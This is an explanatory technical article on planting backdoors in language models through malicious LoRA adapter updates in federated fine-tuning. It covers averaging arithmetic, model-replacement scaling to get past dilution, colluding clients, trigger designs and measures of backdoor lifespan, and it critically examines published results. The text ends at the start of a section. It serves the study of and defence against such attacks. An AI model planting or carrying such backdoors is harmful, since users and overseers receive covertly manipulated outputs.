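# Backdoors Planted Through Low-Rank Adapter Updates in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning

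## Federated fine-tuning with adapters, and what a backdoor in it is

Federated learning trains one model on data that many parties hold and do not want to share. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them into a shared model. In federated fine-tuning, the parties start from a pretrained large language model and adapt it to their own tasks. They usually leave the model's original weights unchanged, train a small added module called an adapter, and send only the adapter to the server.

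Federated fine-tuning keeps participants' text private, but it also prevents the server from inspecting their training data. A malicious participant can send an adapter that plants a backdoor, a hidden behavior that makes the shared model misbehave whenever a chosen word or phrase appears in the input and behave normally otherwise. Researchers study whether a backdoor survives averaging with honest updates, how long it lasts after the attacker leaves, whether the server can detect it, and whether training adapters instead of all the model's weights makes the attack easier or harder.

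### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. What people type and photograph is good training data but also private, so the researchers proposed leaving it on the device. The field still uses their terms, in which each participant is a client and a server coordinates training in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients, which train it on their own data and return their updates. The server combines these updates before starting the next round.

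In *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023) applied the scheme to instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers. They called their version FedIT. To simulate a federation, they split a public collection of about 15,000 such examples, written by employees of the software company Databricks, among ten clients. Some clients had no examples of certain kinds of task.

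In federated fine-tuning with adapters, every client has a copy of the same language model, whose weights stay frozen. In each round, the server selects clients and sends them the current adapter. Each selected client attaches the adapter to its copy of the model and trains on its private text, which changes only the adapter's weights. The client then sends back the updated adapter, but not the text. The server averages the adapters it receives and sends the average to the clients it selects for the next round.

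The standard averaging rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. Let Pₖ be the adapter that client k returns, nₖ the number of training examples that client holds, and n the total number of examples across the clients in the round. The new shared adapter is then

P = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Pₖ

A client with 1,000 of the round's 10,000 examples contributes a tenth of the result. Its weight depends only on how many examples it has, not on what they contain or whether the client trained honestly, so only the other clients' adapters in the sum dilute a malicious one.

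Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues found this when they averaged two small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits from different random initial weights. When both networks started from the same weights, their average fitted the full training set better than either network did alone. FedAvg relies on this, which is why all clients in a round start from the same shared weights. A malicious client therefore receives the exact current weights of the model it wants to alter in every round that selects it.

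### What the clients send

Adapters are one of several methods for federated fine-tuning. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full-parameter fine-tuning, in which clients train and transmit every weight, from parameter-efficient methods, which train a small part of the model or a small addition to it. It treats prompt tuning as a separate category. Full-parameter training often gives the best results, but few clients have the resources to compute and send billions of numbers each round. The usual choice is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the mainstream method for federated instruction tuning.

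LoRA comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs in order to take on a new task is much simpler than the model itself. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, big grids of numbers that multiply the signal passing through each layer. Full fine-tuning turns such a matrix W₀ into W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix of the same size. LoRA freezes W₀ and allows only changes of the form ΔW = BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

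h = W₀x + BAx

The thin matrices B and A are the factors, and r is the rank. (Some papers write the product as AB.) In BAx, A reduces the input x to r numbers, and B expands those back to full width. The adapter can therefore add only a mixture of at most r fixed directions, the columns of B, to the output. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter initially changes nothing. A constant, α/r, scales the product.

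A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536 (4096 × 8 in B and 8 × 4096 in A), or one 256th as many. For a whole model, the ratio depends on the rank and on which matrices get an adapter. The 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned had 17.9 million trainable parameters, 0.26% of the total. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, which reduced storage per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

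After training, anyone who has the model can add BA to W₀ and store the sum as an ordinary weight matrix. The merged model runs as fast as the original. If the adapter carried a backdoor, it is now in the model's own weights, with no separate module left to remove.

LoRA complicates the averaging. It changes the model through the product BA, but FedIT applies FedAvg to the two factors separately. In the notation of *FLoRIST* (2025), a later aggregation method, the server computes A = Σₖ (nₖ/n)Aₖ and B = Σₖ (nₖ/n)Bₖ. The product of these averages generally differs from the average of the products, so the shared model does not receive the exact mean of the clients' changes. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) describes several ways around this. FFA-LoRA keeps A fixed at a common starting value and has the clients train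 only B, which makes the average exact. FLoRA stacks the clients' factors instead of averaging them. An attack result for one of these aggregation methods may not hold for another.

A soft prompt is smaller still and leaves the weight matrices untouched. Before a language model processes a text, it converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed additional vectors in front of those and trained them while the whole model stayed frozen. The added vectors act like an instruction before the input, but they need not correspond to real words. For the largest version of the T5 language model, with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers. On this model, soft prompts (100 vectors long by default) matched full fine-tuning on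 SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, but on smaller models they did worse. In a federation, clients would train and send only the prompt, so a malicious client could alter only these vectors.

### What counts as a backdoor

Zhao and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that gives the attacker's chosen output when the input contains the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. For example, a federation might train a model to label restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and one client might want every review that mentions an umbrella to be labeled positive. The backdoor is in place if the model labels a scathing review containing the word "umbrella" as positive but labels all other reviews as well as it would have without the backdoor. This normal behavior keeps the backdoor hidden, because tests on ordinary reviews won't show anything wrong.

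A backdoor's trigger can be something that already occurs in ordinary inputs. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the paper that brought the problem to wide attention, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) give the example of an image classifier that labels all purple cars as birds. Because purple cars exist, the backdoor can activate without further action by the attacker. They call this a semantic backdoor, as opposed to one that needs a special pattern of pixels. Text triggers can also be natural or artificial. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) reports experiments comparing an ordinary adverb with letter strings that hardly ever occur in real questions.

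General damage to the model is not a backdoor. A client that sends random numbers may make the shared model worse at labeling all reviews, and some attackers want only that, or want to keep training from converging. A client might also push the model to answer "positive" to everything. Reviews that mention umbrellas would then always be labeled positive, but this would not be a backdoor, because every other review would be labeled positive too.

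Whether a model behaves "normally" has to be measured. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five backdoor attacks on federated LoRA fine-tuning and also checked how well the models did their main task. It reports a perplexity of about 255,700 under plain FedAvg. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so guessing at random from the 32,000-token vocabulary of LLaMA 2, one of the three models tested, would score 32,000. If the reported figure is an ordinary per-token perplexity, the model did worse than chance on its main task, and it is hard to say that it behaved normally.

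In chat models, a backdoor can be confused with a general loss of safety training. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can erode that training. An attacker may want refusals to disappear only when the trigger is present, which would be a backdoor, but end up with a model that refuses less often in general. Chen and colleagues saw this when they simulated ten clients, up to four of them malicious, fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B-Chat with rank-32 adapters under FedAvg. In one attack, which used a single fixed trigger word, the model complied with 48% of harmful test requests when the trigger was present and 44% when it was absent, a difference of about four requests in a test set of 100. This attack therefore caused mostly a general loss of safety training. The malicious clients do seem to have been responsible, because both rates fell to 1% when the server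 used a filter meant to exclude such clients.

### Where a backdoor can come from

The main case here is the malicious client, which deliberately sends a harmful update, but a backdoor can also enter through clients that follow every rule. Zhao and colleagues study federations of organizations that collect training text from users and third parties. An outsider can slip poisoned examples into those sources, and honest clients then unknowingly train on them. In the study's simulations, which spread the contamination evenly over all clients, the shared model began to show the backdoor when around 2% of the examples were poisoned. Defenses that look for a few odd clients among many normal ones have little to detect in this case, because every client is slightly contaminated.

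The server can also plant a backdoor. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that federated learning requires some trust in whoever coordinates it. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a malicious server reconstructs text from a portion of the clients' gradients, uses it to build a poisoned training set, and plants a backdoor in a question-answering model such as LLaMA-3.1-8B. Such a server does not have to get past averaging or its own checks, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a single client could do.

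The simplest malicious client only poisons its data. It adds triggered examples with the target output to its training set, runs the prescribed training, and sends the resulting update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who controls a client can also change how it trains, modify the weights after training and before sending them, and adjust all of this from round to round. They called this broader attack "model poisoning." On a next-word prediction task with 80,000 participants, they needed 8 malicious clients to make the backdoor work half the time, while an attacker who only poisoned data needed 400. That experiment predates LoRA, and its clients sent updates to the whole model.

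A study in which the attackers only poison their data shows what an unskilled attacker, or an outsider who has contaminated an honest client's sources, could do. It probably understates what a skilled attacker could do. Some studies combine data poisoning with direct changes to the updates. In Chen and colleagues' study, the malicious clients poison half of their data and also enlarge their updates slightly before sending them.

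### How to measure one

Two easily confused quantities describe the size of an attack. The attacker share is the fraction of clients that the attacker controls. The poison ratio is the fraction of training examples that carry the trigger and the target output, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to one client's data or all clients' data. If four of ten clients are malicious and each poisons half of its examples, the attacker share is 40% and the poison ratio is 50% within each malicious client's data. If all ten clients hold equal amounts of data, the poison ratio is 20% overall.

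Success is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's target output. ASR covers only the first of the two conditions. Its counterpart is the untriggered rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model still gives the target output. The model that calls every review positive has a rate of 100% on both measures, and its untriggered rate shows that it isn't responding to the trigger.

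Real results show the same problem in milder form. With the single-word trigger, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and FedAvg, Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 71% for an attack that makes the model answer general instructions with insults, and one of 73% for an attack that makes it mislabel the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. On ASR alone the two look equally successful. The untriggered rates were 0% and 51%. In the first case the trigger accounts for the whole effect, and in the second for about 22 percentage points of it. (One sentence in the paper swaps the names of the two rates, but its tables and discussion fit only this reading.)

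Many papers give no untriggered rate. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), on image classifiers, names accuracy on clean inputs and ASR as the two typical measures, and *Revisiting Backdoor Threat* uses the same pair for language models. These two measures are often enough for a classifier with many classes, because a model that gave the target label indiscriminately would lose most of its clean accuracy. They work less well for a model that writes free text, which can answer trivia questions as accurately as before and still have become more willing to comply with harmful requests, with or without a trigger.

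An ASR also depends on when it is measured. The attack window is the span of rounds in which malicious clients take part, and an ASR measured during it describes a backdoor that the attacker is still renewing. Chen and colleagues' attackers take part in every round, so the reported ASRs cannot show whether the backdoor would persist after the attackers left. The lifespan measures this persistence as the number of rounds after the attack window during which the ASR stays above a stated threshold. In an experiment on image classifiers in *Infighting in the Dark* (2024), the attack window lasted 100 rounds and training continued for another 900. The ASR was still above 90% at the end, so the lifespan was more than 900 rounds, but its exact length is unknown.

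The threshold has to suit the task. *Neurotoxin* (2022), a study of long-lasting backdoors, sets it at 75% for tasks with two classes, because a model with no backdoor would hit the target about half the time. *Chameleon* (2023) uses a 50% threshold and reports a "50%-lifespan" for backdoors in image classifiers. The same attack had a lifespan of 661 rounds when the clients' data were fairly similar and 261 when the data were more unevenly divided, so any report of a lifespan also needs to state the setting.

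## What the arithmetic of averaging predicts

FedAvg is a weighted sum, so a few lines of algebra give a first estimate of how much of a malicious client's work reaches the shared model. Suppose N clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and client k changes the shared weights P by Δₖ, its update. The new shared weights are

P′ = P + (1/N) · Σₖ Δₖ

The formula is the same whether P stands for all of a model's weights or only for an adapter's.

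### Dilution and model replacement

Averaging multiplies each of the N clients' updates by 1/N. Suppose one of ten clients tries to plant a backdoor by raising a particular model weight from 0.50 to 0.70, and the other nine leave that weight unchanged. The new shared value is 0.52, so the average keeps a tenth of the attacker's change.

That tenth stays in the model until a later update removes it. If the same client added 0.20 in each of ten rounds, and no other client changed the weight, the shared value would still reach 0.70. Averaging slows the planting of a backdoor, but the backdoor fades only if honest clients' training happens to push the weights back. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw both effects when their attackers only poisoned data. Averaging cancelled most of each malicious contribution, the rest soon faded from the shared model, and the attacker had to be selected often to make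 any progress.

Their alternative, model replacement, offsets the dilution in advance. The attacker trains a backdoored model X and wants the next shared model to equal it. An update of X − P would take the shared model only 1/N of the way there, so the attacker multiplies it by N before sending it:

P′ = P + (1/N) · N(X − P) + (1/N) · Σ Δₖ = X + (1/N) · Σ Δₖ

The remaining sum covers only the honest clients. It is small when the shared model has nearly converged, because honest updates then mostly cancel. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on whole models rather than adapters. They used an image classifier (ResNet18, trained on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset) and a recurrent network that predicted the next word in Reddit posts. One malicious client, selected in a single round, immediately raised the ASR to almost 100%. Data poisoning alone failed in the same test.

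The weakness of model replacement is its size. An update multiplied by N has N times the norm, or length, and a server can refuse to accept such lengths. Under norm clipping with a limit M, the server replaces each update by

Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖/M)

Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than M to length M and leaves the rest unchanged. When the server averages N updates, no client can then move the shared model by more than M/N in one round, however much it scales its update.

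Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, measured how a limit on update norms affects an attacker who knows the limit and stays within it. They trained a small image network on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, one of them always malicious. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. With a limit of 3, the attacker could move the averaged model by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round, and the attack largely failed, with almost no loss of performance on the main task. A limit of 5, which allows about 0.17 per round, did not stop the attack.

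A limit of this kind caps how far the attacker can push the model in each round, but it doesn't cap the total over many rounds. At 0.1 per round, twenty rounds of pushing in one direction would add up to 2 if nothing pushed back. In this experiment the honest clients' updates probably did push back, because those clients could hold correctly labeled examples of the digits the attacker wanted misread.

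### Why aligned updates survive

If k of the N clients send the same update u, their joint contribution is (k/N)u. Four attackers among ten clients keep 40% of their intended change without scaling anything. Updates that have nothing to do with each other add up much more slowly. The squared length of a sum of updates is

‖Σ Δₖ‖² = Σ ‖Δₖ‖² + 2 · Σ Δᵢ·Δⱼ

where the last sum runs over all pairs of clients. Unrelated updates are close to perpendicular, which makes the products Δᵢ·Δⱼ close to zero. The sum of N such updates, each of length 1, therefore has length √N, and their average has length 1/√N.

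Suppose a server averages updates from 100 clients, and each update has length 1. If 90 of the updates are honest and point in unrelated directions, together they move the shared model by √90/100, or about 0.095. If the other 10 are malicious and identical, they move it by 10/100, or 0.10. On these assumptions, a tenth of the clients can shift the model as far as all the others combined.

Honest updates roughly fit this picture. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) trained on text from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found that client updates under FedAvg were, on average, almost perpendicular to one another. The norm of their average fell in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of clients, as the formula predicts.

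The clients' updates must be partly related, or the federation would learn nothing. In *How Much Regularization Survives Averaging?*, Yan, Kuroda and colleagues (2026) split each update into a part μ that all clients share and an individual part with average squared length σ². For N clients, the squared length of the sum is about N²‖μ‖² + Nσ², so the shared part's contribution grows with N² and the individual parts' contribution only with N. To see how large the shared part is, they divided the squared length of the sum by the sum of the squared lengths. This ratio is N if all clients make the same update and 1 if their updates are unrelated.

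With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ten clients per round, the ratio was 1.19 in an ordinary training setup. By their estimates, the shared part made up about 2% of a single update's squared length, but about 18% after averaging. The cause of the disagreement was a surprise. Making the clients' data far more or less alike moved the ratio only between 1.17 and 1.50, whereas having each client take one step computed on all its data, instead of many steps on random batches, raised it to 8.96. Honest clients with similar data thus send nearly unrelated updates, mostly because each samples its batches at random. (The study had no attackers, and it covers one architecture and one dataset.)

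The same noise affects malicious clients that only poison their data and otherwise train as prescribed. Their updates also differ from each other, and only the component that serves the backdoor adds up in proportion to k. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* bases its account of poisoned text on this component, treats it as one direction common to the updates of all affected clients, and tests the account with a measured signal-to-noise ratio. Averaging strengthens any component that clients' updates share relative to their individual noise, whether it serves the backdoor or the task.

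Some methods compensate for the shrinkage that averaging causes. In *Stabilized Fine-Tuning with LoRA in Federated Learning*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the adapter's product by α√(N/r) instead of the usual α/r, because the average of many clients' factors varies less than one client's factors do. They use a scheme where clients share only A and keep B local. Multiplying the whole product by a constant enlarges the honest and malicious parts equally, so it does not by itself change the balance between them.

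### Averaging the two factors separately

So far each update has been a single list of numbers, but FedIT averages LoRA's two factors separately. Let all clients start the round from the shared factors B and A, and let client i return Bᵢ = B + dBᵢ and Aᵢ = A + dAᵢ. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, expand the result. With equal clients, the product of the averaged factors is

BA + (1/N) · Σᵢ (dBᵢA + B dAᵢ) + (1/N²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ dBᵢdAⱼ

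If the server could average the clients' products instead, it would get

BA + (1/N) · Σᵢ (dBᵢA + B dAᵢ) + (1/N) · Σᵢ dBᵢdAᵢ

Product averaging and factor averaging give the same first-order terms, in which only one factor has changed, each with weight 1/N. The two methods differ only in the second-order terms. A client's own dBᵢdAᵢ has weight 1/N under product averaging and 1/N² under factor averaging, or 1/10 and 1/100 with ten clients.

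How much of the attacker's change is lost by averaging the factors separately depends on how far they move in a round. Suppose B and A are single numbers, both equal to 1, and one client in ten raises each to 1.5 while the others change nothing. Averaging the products gives 1.125, while averaging the factors gives 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025, so the attacker loses 18% of the change that averaging the products would have produced. If the client raises each factor only to 1.05, the loss is about 2%. In the first round B starts at zero, which removes the term B dAᵢ, but dBᵢA still enters with weight 1/N.

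The expansion can also be written using the whole factors. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) do this in *FLoRA* and find that client k's product BₖAₖ receives weight pₖ², where pₖ is its share of the data. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) gives the weight as 1/m² for m equal clients. Both results are correct, but they do not mean that one client in ten keeps only a hundredth of its influence, because the cross terms BₖAⱼ also contain client k's changes. Every Aⱼ started from the same A, so each of these terms includes dBₖA, and adding them up restores the first-order weight of 1/N.

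The second-order cross terms dBᵢdAⱼ pair one client's B with another client's A. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these products "chimeric" because their two factors come from training on different data and their product matches no client's actual adaptation. Among honest clients, they are a source of error. But if k of N clients collude and send identical changes, all k² products of their dB and dA equal the intended dB·dA, so the second-order part is scaled by (k/N)². With ten clients, a lone attacker keeps 1% of it, compared with 10% if the server averaged the products directly, and four attackers keep 16% compared with 40%. Separate averaging therefore hinders a coordinated group less than it hinders a single attacker.

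The exact average of the clients' products can have a higher rank than the adapters themselves. Ten products of rank 8 can average to a matrix of rank 80, which no longer fits into rank-8 factors for the next round. FLoRA's stacked factors have this larger rank, and Wang and colleagues apply each client's weight to only one of its two factors, because applying it to both would square it. Other methods compress the averaged product back to a lower rank by keeping its strongest directions. This compression might remove a weak backdoor but would keep one strong enough to be among those directions.

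Some methods also eliminate the second-order terms. FFA-LoRA fixes A, so every dAᵢ is zero. Ma and colleagues train both factors in the same round but pair the columns of B with the rows of A, and for each pair the server lets clients change only one of the two. Either way, all products dBᵢdAⱼ are zero, so averaging the factors is exact. Under any exact method, a client's entire contribution has weight 1/N, as in full-parameter FedAvg.

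LoRA's two factors alone give little protection against a backdoor. They weaken one part of a lone attacker's update, and that part is small when the factors change little between rounds. Model replacement still works in principle, since it acts on whatever numbers the server averages. A norm limit becomes harder to interpret, because the norm of the factors differs from the norm of their product.

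### A toy model of planting and forgetting

The formulas above cover one round. Over many rounds, attackers strengthen the backdoor while honest training weakens it. *Neurotoxin* describes the weakening with a single weight that an attacker has raised. Once the attacker is gone, any round of honest training may push the weight back down, so the change is less likely to remain after each round. If each round has a constant probability f of reversing the change, it survives t rounds with probability (1 − f)ᵗ.

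The following model is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience and not fitted to any experiment. Let b be the strength of a backdoor, starting at zero. In each round honest training removes a fraction f of it, and attackers, while they take part, add a fixed amount s:

during the attack: b becomes (1 − f)b + s

afterwards: b becomes (1 − f)b

The push s already accounts for dilution, so it grows with the attacker share. After T rounds of attack, the backdoor's strength is (s/f)(1 − (1 − f)ᵀ), which approaches a ceiling of s/f.

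Now compare two kinds of learner. The faster one has f = 0.02 and s = 0.018. The slower one does everything at half the speed, with f = 0.01 and s = 0.009. Both have the same ceiling, 0.9. Counting the lifespan as the number of rounds until b falls to 0.2 gives these values:

| Attack window | Faster learner: strength at the end | Faster learner: lifespan | Slower learner: strength at the end | Slower learner: lifespan |
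|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 rounds | 0.41 | about 35 rounds | 0.23 | about 16 rounds |
| 45 rounds | 0.54 | about 49 rounds | 0.33 | about 49 rounds |
| 200 rounds | 0.88 | about 74 rounds | 0.78 | about 135 rounds |

After a short attack, the slower learner has barely taken up the backdoor and soon drops below the threshold. After a long attack, it has nearly caught up with the faster learner and then forgets at half the rate. Slow learning therefore shortens the backdoor's lifespan when the attack window is under about 45 rounds and lengthens it when the window is longer.

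With a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the slower learner already lasts longer after 30 rounds of attack, at about 85 rounds compared with 70. Changing the attack window or the threshold can therefore reverse a ranking of two training methods by lifespan.

Slower learning helps the backdoor last only if forgetting also slows. If the push is halved to 0.009 while f stays at 0.02, the lifespan is about 1 round after the short attack and 39 after the long one, shorter than the faster learner's in both cases. Low-rank adapters may be such slower learners. In honest federations, *Heterogeneous LoRA for Federated Fine-tuning of On-Device Foundation Models* (2024) found that lower ranks needed more rounds to reach good performance, while higher ranks got there sooner and then overfitted. That result concerns the main task. Testing whether a low rank also slows the forgetting of a backdoor would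 require experiments that vary the rank and measure the lifespan.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Averaging combines weights linearly, but a network's behavior is not a linear function of its weights, so ASR need not be proportional to b. The toy model also allows b to exceed 1. Doubling the faster learner's push would give a ceiling of 1.8, which is meaningless as a success rate. A real backdoor also need not fade steadily. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image classifiers, the ASR dropped after a single-round attack and then rose again with no attacker present. Their explanation is that most models close to the attacker's lack the backdoor, but the attack had shifted training toward a region where later models have it.

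*Revisiting Backdoor Threat* models the attacker's push as rising, peaking and then decaying, because training on examples that the model already answers as the attacker wants barely changes the model further.

How quickly a backdoor is forgotten depends on when it is planted. In the word-prediction task, backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last a long time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the honest clients' updates, which at first overwrite the backdoor together because all the clients are learning the same common patterns. Later the updates reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and mostly cancel out.

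f depends at least as much on the honest clients' training as on the backdoor. The original evaluation of one attack on image classifiers sharply lowered the honest clients' learning rate just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame (2025) reran the attack with a constant learning rate in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, the 50%-lifespan fell by up to 79%, although accuracy on the main task also fell by up to 9.7%.

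Differences between the clients' data should also affect f, since a client with examples resembling the triggered ones will correct the backdoor, while other clients may not affect it. The direction of the effect is hard to predict. *Chameleon* compares three attacks on image classifiers as the clients' data become less alike. The 50%-lifespan of one attack fell from 229 rounds to 193 and then 137. Neurotoxin's rose from 112 to 230, then slipped to 214. The lifespan of Chameleon's own attack partly recovered to 393 after the drop described earlier.

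Finally, the toy attackers push in every round, while a real server picks clients at random. With 30 clients per round and one client in 30 malicious, a little over a third of the rounds would contain no attacker. Sun and colleagues compared random selection with a fixed schedule that had the same average number of attackers per round, and found the attack only slightly more effective under the fixed schedule. The attack worked much less well when the attacker share fell to 0.33%, or one malicious client every ten rounds. The toy model shows the same effect. When the faster learner is pushed by 0.018 only once in ten rounds, it levels off just under 0.1 and never reaches the threshold of 0.2.

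## Simulated attacks on language models trained with LoRA

Averaging weakens a lone attacker's adapter and favors attackers who act together, but the number of attackers needed to backdoor a real language model cannot be calculated from arithmetic alone. Four recent simulations offer some evidence. In one, up to four of ten clients are malicious. In two others, every client is honest, but some or all of them train on contaminated text. In the fourth, a single attacker exchanges adapters with its neighbors in a network without a server. The reported ASRs range from 0% to almost 100%, but some of the highest figures for the malicious clients do not measure a backdoor.

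### Malicious clients: five triggers and four targets

Chen and colleagues attacked three models, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B (below, LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral). All ten clients take part in every round and train a rank-32 adapter for up to 15 steps before sending it. The malicious clients attack from the first round to the last and multiply their updates by 1.2. The main text gives the number of rounds as 20 and the appendix as 10. The five attacks, which the researchers took from work on centralized training, differ in their triggers:

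- BadNets puts one made-up word at a random place in the prompt.
- MTBA (multi-trigger backdoor attack) has three trigger words and puts one of them, picked at random, in each poisoned prompt.
- CTBA (composite trigger backdoor attack) scatters all three words through the same prompt and should activate only when they appear together.
- VPI (virtual prompt injection) opens the prompt with a short phrase that announces a topic.
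- Sleeper opens the prompt with a statement of the current year.

The researchers combined each trigger with four target behaviors: answering ordinary instructions with insults, refusing ordinary instructions, labeling sentences from film reviews as negative, and complying with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. The training sets were small, with 420 examples for harmful requests and 1,000 for each of the other targets. Each test used 100 prompts.

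The table gives the results under plain FedAvg, averaged over the five triggers. Each cell shows the ASR followed by the untriggered rate.

| Target behavior | LLaMA | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 68% / 1% | 34% / 5% | 24% / 0% |
| Refusals | 61% / 0% | 56% / 0% | 32% / 1% |
| "Negative" label | 72% / 45% | 70% / 37% | 61% / 38% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 47% / 44% | 32% / 30% | 43% / 51% |

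The first two rows show backdoors, because the models almost never insulted a user or refused an ordinary instruction without the trigger. The ASR varied widely around the averages, though. For insults on LLaMA, it was 44% with Sleeper and 92% with CTBA. On Mistral, it ranged from 7% with Sleeper to 38% with VPI.

The third row is harder to interpret because "negative" is the correct label for some of the test sentences, and an accurate model would give it to them with or without a trigger. When the server filtered out most of the malicious clients, LLaMA still labeled roughly 40% of the sentences negative both with and without the trigger, so most of the 45% labeled negative without a trigger in this row are probably correct. The trigger could then change only the other 55% of the sentences, and it changed about half of them. The backdoor is therefore fairly strong, though weaker than an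 ASR of 72% suggests.

In the last row, the trigger made almost no difference in any attack on any model, as the first section described for BadNets on LLaMA. LLaMA's largest gap was with Sleeper, where it complied with 57 of 100 triggered requests and 45 untriggered ones. With samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a gap of 12 could be due to chance, especially since it is the largest of fifteen comparisons. Mistral complied more often *without* the trigger in all five attacks, which no backdoor would explain.

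Chen and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak has no specific target text, so the model learns a general willingness to comply, which can appear without the trigger. An earlier experiment in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) supports this reading. Malicious clients compromised the shared model's safety training just by replacing their data with examples of unsafe answers.

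### More attackers and more poison

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of malicious clients, apparently for insults on LLaMA. With one, two and three malicious clients, the average ASR under FedAvg was 10%, 16% and 38%. With four, as in the table above, it was 68%. Doubling the attacker share from 20% to 40% more than quadrupled the ASR. Averaging alone would only double the attackers' contribution to the update, so the rest of the increase presumably comes from the model's nonlinear response to it.

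The results for individual attacks are less regular. VPI reached 0% with one malicious client, 36% with two, 4% with three and 81% with four. Adding a third attacker should not weaken the attack, so some of this must be variation between runs.

Average ASR also rose with the share of its own data that each malicious client poisoned, from 28% at a poison ratio of 20% to 53% at 40%, 59% at 60% and 75% at 80%. (The text gives the first figure as 38%, but the rows of the table average 28%.) MTBA, however, reached 53% in the main experiment, where the poison ratio was 50%, and only 34% at a ratio of 60%. If the two runs had otherwise identical settings, as they seem to, chance can move a single result by around 20 points.

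When the malicious clients multiplied their updates by 2 instead of 1.2, the shared model collapsed and kept repeating one of the trigger words. Model replacement would require a factor of ten in a federation of ten clients. Chen and colleagues write that classical scaling attacks are difficult to apply in this setting and often leave the model unusable, but they don't explain why. One possible reason is that LoRA multiplies two matrices, so doubling the changes to both quadruples the product of those changes. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the only evidence of the collapse is one brief description.

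### Problems with these figures

Three oddities affect how far one can rely on the study.

The smallest problem is that the text swaps the names of the triggered and untriggered rates. This does not change the numbers in the tables.

The second concerns the paper's claim that differences between the clients' data substantially strengthen the attacks. The researchers sorted the training text into five categories by length and divided them among the clients using a parameter α, where smaller values make the split more uneven. The average ASR was 56% at α = 0.1, 62% at 0.5, 68% at 10 and 73% at 100, compared with 66% for identically distributed data. The text gives 62% as the result for α = 0.1, but even that would be lower than the 66% for identically distributed data.

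If anything, the table suggests the opposite. Nearly all of the drop comes from MTBA, which fell from 50% with identical data to 6% with the most uneven split. The other four attacks averaged 70% and 68% in those two settings. Results from clients that differ in text length are also weak evidence about federations whose clients differ in subject or language.

The third is the perplexity of about 255,700 discussed in the first section. BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, was also poor at 0.0095. With the malicious clients filtered out, BLEU rose only to 0.0133, while perplexity fell to 353. The paper does not state which model or attack these scores belong to, and it gives none for a federation without attackers. The poor scores could therefore result from the attack, the fine-tuning setup or the way the researchers computed them.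 The low untriggered rates for insults and refusals still show that the trigger controlled those two behaviors, but they do not show that the model gave useful answers without the trigger.

The percentages raise further doubts. Mistral's 7.35% is impossible with 100 prompts but matches 5 out of 68, so the study may have left some of Mistral's answers unscored. For refusals, each of Qwen's five ASRs is 4.7 to 5.8 points below LLaMA's, and the gaps between separate tests of 100 prompts would normally vary much more. The study is still useful because its broad pattern agrees with other work, but differences of a few points in its tables are not reliable.

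### Contaminated text at honest clients

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* simulates ten honest clients with poisoned training text. It fine-tunes Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer trivia questions, using rank-4 adapters, 100 rounds and similar data at every client. The trigger is either an ordinary adverb or one of several rare letter strings.

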